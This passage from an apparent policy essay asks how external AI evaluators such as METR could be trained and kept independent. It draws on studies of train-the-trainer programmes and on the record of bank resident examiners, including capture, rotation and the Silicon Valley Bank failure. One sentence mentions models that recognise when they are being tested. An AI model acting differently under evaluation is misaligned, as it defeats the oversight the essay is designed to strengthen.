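With only 12 programmes divided among three conditions, the trial could have missed a moderate difference between the two kinds of teacher. Its evidence on self-study is more convincing. *A Randomized Trial of Methods to Help Clinicians Learn Motivational Interviewing* (Miller, Yahne and colleagues) found something similar among 140 professionals: all four groups that attended a workshop gained more than those who taught themselves. These results suggest that published guides and software, such as those from UK AISI, may not be enough to train evaluators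 without a teacher.

### What the systematic reviews counted

Systematic reviews cover more programmes than any single trial but provide much less evidence about skill. *The most effective way of delivering a train-the-trainers program* (Pearce, Mann and colleagues, 2012) searched 15 databases and accepted only studies with an objective measure taken more than a week after the training. This excluded programmes that had only asked people whether they enjoyed the course.

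More recently, Nexø, Kingod and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of train-the-trainer programs on the continued professional development of nurses*, found 11 studies with 13 outcomes. Ten measured knowledge, two measured skills and one measured practice. All 13 were favourable. The reviewers concluded that such programmes can improve nurses' knowledge, but that there were too few results on skills or practice to combine. They counted favourable results, which does not show how large the benefits were. They also called for studies that compare these programmes with other kinds of training, since a nurse can learn something from a new instructor but less than they would have learned from an expert.

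The wider literature on training health workers has the same weakness. In *Systematic review of the effect of training interventions*, Hatfield, Withers and Greaves (2020) found 12 randomised trials that measured how well staff delivered advice on healthy behaviour after training, and judged all of them to be at high risk of bias on that measure. *The Improvement in the Clinical Management of Patients Undergoing Palliative Care*, which reviews programmes where specialist teams train primary care staff, notes that staff reported many of the results themselves and that few studies showed effects on patients.

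Self-reports are a poor substitute for observed skill. In the Connecticut trial, clinicians' opinions of their own ability mostly failed to match raters' assessments of the recordings, regardless of who had taught the clinicians. Surveys of how ready new AI evaluators feel would probably be a similarly poor measure of their skill.

### Skill after a second round

Callaway, Varghese and colleagues (2025), in *An Examination of Training Quality and Provider Outcomes Across Two Generations*, studied two rounds of training in a sleep treatment at community mental health centres in California. Two experts taught the first round. They then prepared 25 of their trainees to become local trainers, with five to seven hours of review sessions in which the new trainers practised presenting the slides. Most of these trainers had used the treatment with three patients or were working towards that.

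In the second round, the local trainers covered the same material as the experts and used slightly more of the recommended teaching techniques, scoring 1.64 out of 3 compared with the experts' 1.46. The researchers had expected the second round to be worse. The local trainers may have found it easier to start a discussion among colleagues they already knew. Second-round trainees were also more likely to have volunteered, whereas managers had strongly encouraged or required many first-round staff to attend.

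On a short knowledge test, the 115 people in the first-round sample averaged 5.5 out of 10 and the 42 in the second averaged 5.0, a drop of about 9% that was not statistically significant. A real loss is still possible, since a rough calculation from the published averages gives a plausible range from a 24% loss to a 6% gain. The sample left out more than half of the people taught in each round, because they had not completed the test or had not consented to the study.

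The study measured trainees' knowledge and attitudes, but not how they treated patients. The courses also included little practice. Raters scored 32 first-round courses and 24 second-round courses, and counted one role-play in each round. Trainees from both rounds could therefore have had similar test scores and similarly weak practical skills.

Earlier studies had mixed results on whether skill is lost when local trainers teach instead of experts. Callaway and colleagues cite some that found no difference in therapists' competence or patients' outcomes. In another, people taught by local trainers submitted poorer case materials than those taught by experts, though still good enough to count as proficient. In a study of a therapy for parents and young children, the second round of trainees knew less and were less satisfied than the first. The researchers suspected that the local trainers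 had done less live observation, review of recorded sessions and individual supervision.

These studies do not support a single figure for the loss in each round. The 0.8 in the growth example is possible, but so is a value close to 1. Studies that include a third round would be more informative because small losses accumulate, and Callaway and colleagues call for them.

### What seems to preserve skill

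The programmes that worked best did more than hold a workshop. In the counselling trial, trainers treated patients under supervision before they taught anyone, and in Connecticut, clinicians received feedback on their own work. *Training substance abuse clinicians in motivational interviewing using live supervision via teleconferencing* states that traditional workshops are relatively ineffective at changing how counsellors work.

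More expert help does not always improve results much. Eiraldi, Lawson and colleagues (2024), in *Implementation fidelity, student outcomes, and cost-effectiveness of train-the-trainer strategies*, compared two versions of a programme for anxious children in 22 urban schools. Both trained the therapists and their supervisors, but in one version the supervisors also consulted an outside expert every week. Therapists in both groups followed the treatment closely, and the children improved by similar amounts. The consultations raised the average cost from $1,002 to $1,431.

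COVID-19 interrupted recruitment, which left the trial too small to detect a modest benefit. Therapists in the cheaper version still had regular supervision from someone at their own agency, and therapists and supervisors who scored below 80% on a test received more training in their weak areas. The trial is some evidence that experts can be less involved once good local supervision exists, but not that trainees can do without supervision.

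Supervision lowers k, the number of trainees per full-time trainer in the growth formula, so a programme that drops supervision will appear to grow faster even if its trainees cannot do the work.

### What carries over to AI evaluation

The methods for measuring skill carry over well to AI safety. A trainee evaluator's work leaves a record of prompts, transcripts, notes and a report, so raters can score it without knowing who taught the trainee. New trainers could also complete evaluations under supervision before they teach, just as the therapists treated patients before teaching. An organisation could start both with its current staff.

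The trainees are less comparable to those in AI safety. More than half of the therapists in the counselling trial had doctorates, and the group had been in their posts for about five or six years on average. They were adding one treatment to a profession they already practised. A machine learning researcher learning a new kind of test is in a similar position, but a newcomer to AI safety may have to learn to write software, run experiments and question a company's claims at the same time. The Pakistani graduates' six months of supervised fieldwork may be a better guide to what such a person needs.

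The treatments also had written manuals that changed little during the trials. In the sleep study, raters checked courses against the manual and found no trainer recommending anything outside it, such as lavender spray. AI evaluators have fewer settled answers to check against. An evaluator who follows last year's checklist could score full marks for adherence but miss a new way that models recognise tests. Competence is the more useful measure here, but raters would need considerable skill to score it.

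A long chain of teaching makes this worse. If each round took nine months and nobody updated the course, people in the third round would start learning methods that were already 18 months old, even if every trainer had passed them on perfectly. AI evaluation methods can change much faster than that. The experts could reduce the delay by teaching new methods directly to everyone, including people who qualified earlier.

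Judgement may be harder to teach than how to deliver a treatment. The closest example in the health literature is probably training in systematic reviewing, which requires researchers to find and weigh the evidence on a question. *Developing sustainable capacity-building in mental health research* reports that 12 newly prepared trainers taught 103 people in Ethiopia, Malawi and Zimbabwe. In the workshops evaluated, scores on a 15-question multiple-choice test rose by about three points. This gain is promising, but someone can pass such a test and still trust a badly designed study.

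AI organisations could run their own trial by randomly assigning trainees to experts or newly prepared instructors, giving everyone the same AI system with planted flaws, and counting the flaws each trainee finds. Suppose trainees taught by experts find 70% of the flaws on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. A trial with about 64 trainees would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 56% among those taught by new instructors, which is the one-fifth loss in the growth example. Detecting a loss of one-twentieth would take about 1,000 trainees. Both trials would need more trainees if a few instructors taught large groups, because one unusually good or bad teacher would affect many results.

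## Resident examiners in large banks

When Anthropic gave METR's six evaluators desks in its offices, it compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. According to Boero, Anthropic reasons that a large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators need people inside to notice dangerous bets in time. Anthropic admits the parallel is imperfect. Banks have hosted examiners for decades, and researchers have measured what happens when examiners are lenient, distant or absent.

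### Who the examiners are and what they can do

Public agencies employ the examiners. According to its *Banking Supervision and Regulation*, the Federal Reserve supervises the holding companies that own banks, along with some state-chartered banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury, supervises national banks. A very large bank can therefore have resident teams from both agencies.

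Each examiner usually covers one kind of risk, such as lending or trading. They read the bank's internal reports, question its managers and test samples of its loans, and the agency uses their findings to rate the bank. Examiners have a legal right to see the bank's records, and a bank can show them privileged legal documents without losing the privilege in a later lawsuit. Anthropic, by contrast, withholds such documents from METR. It also withholds model architecture because evaluators may work for other companies too, but Boero reports that Anthropic will generally try to share the architecture when there is a strong enough reason.

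New examiners take courses and work on examinations under experienced colleagues, often at small banks first. They must then pass a test to earn a commission, which qualifies them to lead an examination. The whole process usually takes three to five years, compared with the one year the growth example assumed for AI evaluators. If training took four years and each full-time trainer could still start four people a year, the teaching cohort would overtake the steady team in the seventh year instead of the third. This estimate is somewhat too pessimistic, since trainee examiners do useful work long before they are commissioned.

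Regulators can also force a bank to act, a power METR does not have over Anthropic. 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026) reports that Julie Andersen Hill, a banking law expert and dean at the University of Wyoming, told CNBC that regulators can order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth, change its management or, in extreme cases, close. They usually start with a formal notice called a "matter requiring attention", which tells the bank to fix a problem.

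The largest banks have large teams of resident examiners. In 2012 The New York Times reported that about 40 examiners from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and 70 OCC staff were working inside JPMorgan Chase. The bank had about 260,000 employees, or roughly 2,400 per examiner. A company of about 14,000 people would have the same ratio with six evaluators. By that measure METR's team is not especially small, though bank examiners have established methods and METR is still inventing many of its own.

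A bank can have many resident examiners and still have them in the wrong places. In 2012, regulators had 110 examiners at JPMorgan but none in its chief investment office, whose trades lost more than $6 billion that year.

| | Examiners at a large bank | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | The regulator | Anthropic |
| Basis for access | Law | Agreement |
| Power to order changes | Yes, through the regulator | None |
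| Findings | Mostly confidential | Public, with redactions |
| Team | About 110 at JPMorgan in 2012 | Six |

Hill thinks the lack of power is a fundamental difference. She said that evaluators look like an internal compliance department if the company picks them, controls what they see and can ignore their conclusions. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had similarly objected that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Both were responding to Amodei's September essay, before Anthropic announced that it could not veto METR's findings.

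That right to publish is METR's one advantage over a bank examiner. When METR found that Anthropic's public risk report understated how fast the company's research was accelerating, METR told the public. A bank examiner who found a similar discrepancy would normally tell the bank and their agency, and depositors might never hear about it. But publicity works only if customers, investors or governments respond. Albert Ziegler, who leads AI work at the security company XBOW and tests unreleased models, told CNBC that evaluators have no veto but can make sure a company knows about a risk when it decides on a release.

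### Beim's review and Segarra's recordings

Capture occurs when overseers drift towards the interests or outlook of those they oversee. After the 2008 financial crisis, William Dudley, president of the New York Fed, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, why the bank had failed to see the crisis coming. PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014) reports that Dudley gave Beim unlimited access. At the time, an internal Federal Reserve memo, *FRB New York Operations Review Internal Team Scope Memorandum* (2009), described the New York Fed's strategic risk as high and increasing because Congress was examining the Fed's record while negotiating new laws.

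Beim's team interviewed staff and described an organisation that deferred to banks and discouraged disagreement. Employees were reluctant to contradict their superiors, and the search for consensus weakened their conclusions. One person said they had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. Beim recommended hiring people who would speak up and encouraging them to do so. His evidence came mostly from interviews after a disaster, when people tend to look for someone to blame, but the witnesses were describing their own employer.

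Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed in 2011 and examined Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and said her superiors pressed her to change that finding. The New York Fed fired her in May 2012, after seven months. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, and in 2014 the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life released parts of the recordings.

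In one recording, examiners discussed a Goldman deal with the Spanish bank Santander that their team leader considered legal but shady. They raised it with Goldman fairly gently. Afterwards a colleague worried that pressing harder might discourage Goldman from volunteering such information in future. The examiners had a legal right to Goldman's records but still wanted to keep its goodwill. An AI evaluator who has access only by agreement has much more reason to worry about losing goodwill.

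The New York Fed categorically rejected the allegations about the integrity of its supervision and said it had dismissed Segarra because of her performance. Goldman said it had arrangements for handling conflicts. A judge dismissed her lawsuit in 2014, largely because the guidance she accused Goldman of breaking was not a law or regulation. The ruling did not settle whether her finding was right. The recordings show one team at one bank, and Segarra chose what to record, but they are better evidence than anyone's recollection. They suggest that the deference Beim described in 2009 had not disappeared more than two years later.

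### Whether examiners should leave the building

One response to capture is to move examiners out of banks and have them visit from the regulator's own offices. They would eat lunch with other examiners and have more chances to compare banks. But they would miss casual conversations with bank staff and might take longer to find out that a department was in trouble.

Some evidence suggests that banks take more risk when their supervisors are farther away. *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks' Risk Taking?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) describes a study of banks whose regulator closed a nearby field office. These banks increased their leverage, relying more on borrowed money, perhaps to a level the regulator would consider too risky. The effect was stronger when the closure lengthened the drive between bank and regulator. The researchers think that nearby supervisors pick up information that is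 hard to find in financial statements.

The study compares near offices with distant ones, so it does not show that examiners need desks inside the bank. A team could work from the regulator's office a few streets away and spend two days a week at the bank. This might work even better for AI companies, because evaluators can read most of the evidence, such as test transcripts and training logs, on a secure computer anywhere. But they would still need regular time in the building. According to Boero, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. People are more likely to do that with someone they see often.

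### Two examiners for the same bank

Another way to detect leniency is to have different examiners assess the same institution. In the United States, state and federal agencies take turns examining most state-chartered banks, at intervals of 12 or 18 months. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) used this rotation to compare the two.

The law fixes the schedule of state and federal examinations, so neither the bank nor the agency can choose who comes next. Any consistent difference between the state and federal ratings of one bank therefore probably comes from the examiners. Comparing the agencies' average ratings across banks would be misleading if one agency examined weaker banks. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, the study covered examinations from 1996 to 2010 at state banks with less than $10 billion in assets and a rating of 3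 or better on a scale from 1 (strongest) to 5. Seru, one of the researchers, said that including the weaker banks did not change the results.

Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners, who partly reversed the downgrades by upgrading banks more often. In an earlier version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues also found that banks reported more bad loans, lower profits and higher capital ratios when a federal agency was in charge. Federal examiners probably made banks admit their losses sooner, since a change of examiner doesn't itself make loans go bad.

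At least some of the state examiners' leniency seems to have been a mistake, although federal examiners could also have been too harsh. The more lenient state examiners were towards a bank, the more likely it was to get into severe trouble later. States with lenient supervision also had more bank failures.

In 2012, Agarwal and colleagues thought capture by the industry could explain some of the differences between states. In the 2013 version of their paper, they attributed the gap between state and federal examiners to differences in how much the examiners cared about the local economy and in their staff and money. They found no support for the theory that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at banks. An examiner can therefore be too lenient without any personal reward, perhaps because a downgrade might reduce lending in the town where the examiner lives. Similarly,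 an AI evaluator might be lenient toward a safety-minded developer out of a well-meant belief that it should stay ahead of its competitors.

AI regulators could copy the rotation, but they would learn much less from it. Suppose one evaluator reports a serious fault in 20% of audits and another in 10%. Regulators would need about 400 audits for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, which would take 80 years with five companies audited once a year. They could compare the evaluators within weeks by giving both the same system with planted flaws. Rotation would still be useful because a company that knew a different evaluator was coming next year would have less reason to hide a problem from the current one.

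### When a regulator lost its staff

In the 1980s the regulator of savings and loan associations, or thrifts, ordered one of its district offices to move from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas as quickly as possible. Thrifts take deposits and mostly make home loans. Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left* reports that 37 of the 48 people in the office's supervision department left rather than move, and most of the other 11 were low-level administrators. Two field agents remained to monitor nearly 500 thrifts. If each agent had visited one thrift every working day, they would have needed about a year to see them all.

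Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, used the move to measure how much supervision matters. They compared thrifts in the affected district with thrifts elsewhere under the same rules. Nothing the thrifts did had caused the move, so for them the loss of staff was close to an accident.

The affected thrifts made riskier loans, grew faster and relied more on low-quality capital, which is less able to absorb losses. They were also more likely to fail, and their failures cost more, partly because the regulator took longer to close insolvent thrifts.

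In 1986 the regulator brought in 250 supervisors and examiners from other districts for a six-week campaign. They added about 29 person-years of work, more than half of what the original 48 people could do in a year. In an earlier version of the study, Kandrac and Schlusche found that the extra risk-taking stopped after the outsiders arrived.

The region's economy is unlikely to explain all of the difference. The district included Texas, where lenders grew rapidly in the early 1980s and suffered when the oil price collapsed in 1986. But Kandrac and Schlusche also looked at similar institutions under a different supervisor, including commercial banks in the same district, and found none of the same patterns.

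The study cannot separate the loss of experience from the loss of staff. The damage might have been smaller if the regulator had replaced all 37 people with beginners the next day, but nobody can say by how much. The study does show that written rules accomplish little without enough people to check compliance. The thrift regulator could also borrow 250 experienced people, whereas an AI regulator that lost its evaluators would find few to borrow.

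Such losses are most likely when the industry is doing well. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, traced the careers of American bank regulators from public CVs and found that more of them left for private jobs during booms. Regulators also seemed to have more trouble keeping staff over time. Federal law makes a senior examiner wait a year before joining a bank they have just overseen, which removes one temptation but does not stop the examiner from leaving public service. The AI industry is booming now, when evaluators' work matters most, so their employers should expect departures.

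### Silicon Valley Bank

Examiners can also fail when they have the access, skill and legal power they need. Silicon Valley Bank, a lender to technology companies, collapsed in March 2023. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose, and alarmed depositors withdrew $42 billion in a day. In a review published the next month, the Federal Reserve (2023) called the collapse a textbook case of mismanagement but also blamed its own supervisors for not acting forcefully enough.

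The examiners had found many of the bank's problems. Shortly before it failed, the bank had 31 open supervisory warnings, about three times the average for similar banks. Examiners noted weaknesses in how it managed interest rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but issued no formal finding on this until November 2022. Supervisors began preparing a stronger agreement with the bank in the summer of 2022, but had not finished it when the bank failed about seven months later.

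The Federal Reserve gave two main reasons for the weak supervision. Supervisors did not fully understand how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew larger and more complex, and they did not do enough to make it fix the problems they had identified. Lack of skill partly explains the first failure but not the second, because an examiner who writes the same criticism three years in a row has understood at least part of the problem.

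The review also blamed a policy change that encouraged supervisors to be less assertive. In *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, bankregblog considered the conclusions about this change the most interesting and the most nebulous in the review. It is hard to prove that a general mood stopped a particular examiner from acting. The Fed was also reviewing itself. Its vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr, led the review and had an incentive to blame policies he had inherited from his predecessor, although he was candid about the failures of the Fed's supervisors.

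Reuters' *US regulators cancel bank exams as Trump rollback gathers pace* (2025) later reported that regulators had postponed, reduced or cancelled some examinations and were using fewer formal notices. Most of the changes concerned less central risks, such as reputation, but some affected critical ones. Staff shortages caused some of the changes. Legal powers therefore protect the public only while an agency's leaders are willing to use them and have enough staff to do so.

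### Rotation, outside review and enforcement

Rotation limits how long an examiner can grow close to one bank. Federal agencies generally move the lead examiner at a large bank after about five years, compared with a limit of seven years for nuclear resident inspectors. Each examiner who moves takes away knowledge of the bank. If a new AI evaluator needed a year to learn a company and worked at half strength during that year, moving everyone every five years would reduce the team's capacity by 10%. Moving them every three years would reduce it by about 17%, or one person's work in a team of six.

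Rotating evaluators probably loses less useful knowledge at an AI company than at a bank, because knowledge of last year's training methods goes out of date quickly even if the evaluator stays. Three years might therefore be a reasonable limit for embedded evaluators, with a month or two of overlap so that the old team can show the new one where to look.

But if capture really sets in within three weeks, rotation cannot help much, and someone from outside needs to check the team's conclusions while the team is still in place. At a bank, an examiner based at another office might read the same evidence and decide separately whether the rating is too generous. The outsider should also report to someone other than the team's own manager. Beim had unlimited access, but his report went to the head of the organisation he was criticising, and it became public only because the commission that investigated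 the financial crisis released it.

At Silicon Valley Bank, a deadline for acting on examiners' warnings would have helped more than another reviewer. A regulator could automatically require a formal order for any serious finding still open after 90 days, unless a senior official signs a written reason to wait. Examiners would then no longer have to persuade their superiors to act each time.

Embedded AI evaluators have no such order to trigger. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, wrote that the company wants the Commerce Department to be able to ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards, backed by an independent evaluator's assessment. thezvi quotes this statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and sharply criticizes the draft bill that prompted it. Under such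 a law, METR's findings could lead to an order, though METR could not issue one itself. That division is sensible, since an evaluator who could block a release alone would face intense pressure from the company, whose staff might also become more guarded.

Court proceedings may be too slow, though, if a company can release a model within days of a warning. A short automatic pause while the court considers the case would deal with this, but it would also delay some models that turn out to be safe. Hill also warned that continuous supervision is expensive and can favour large firms, which can afford it more easily than small competitors. For AI, a law could limit both problems by applying the pause only to the few companies whose models might cause a catastrophe.
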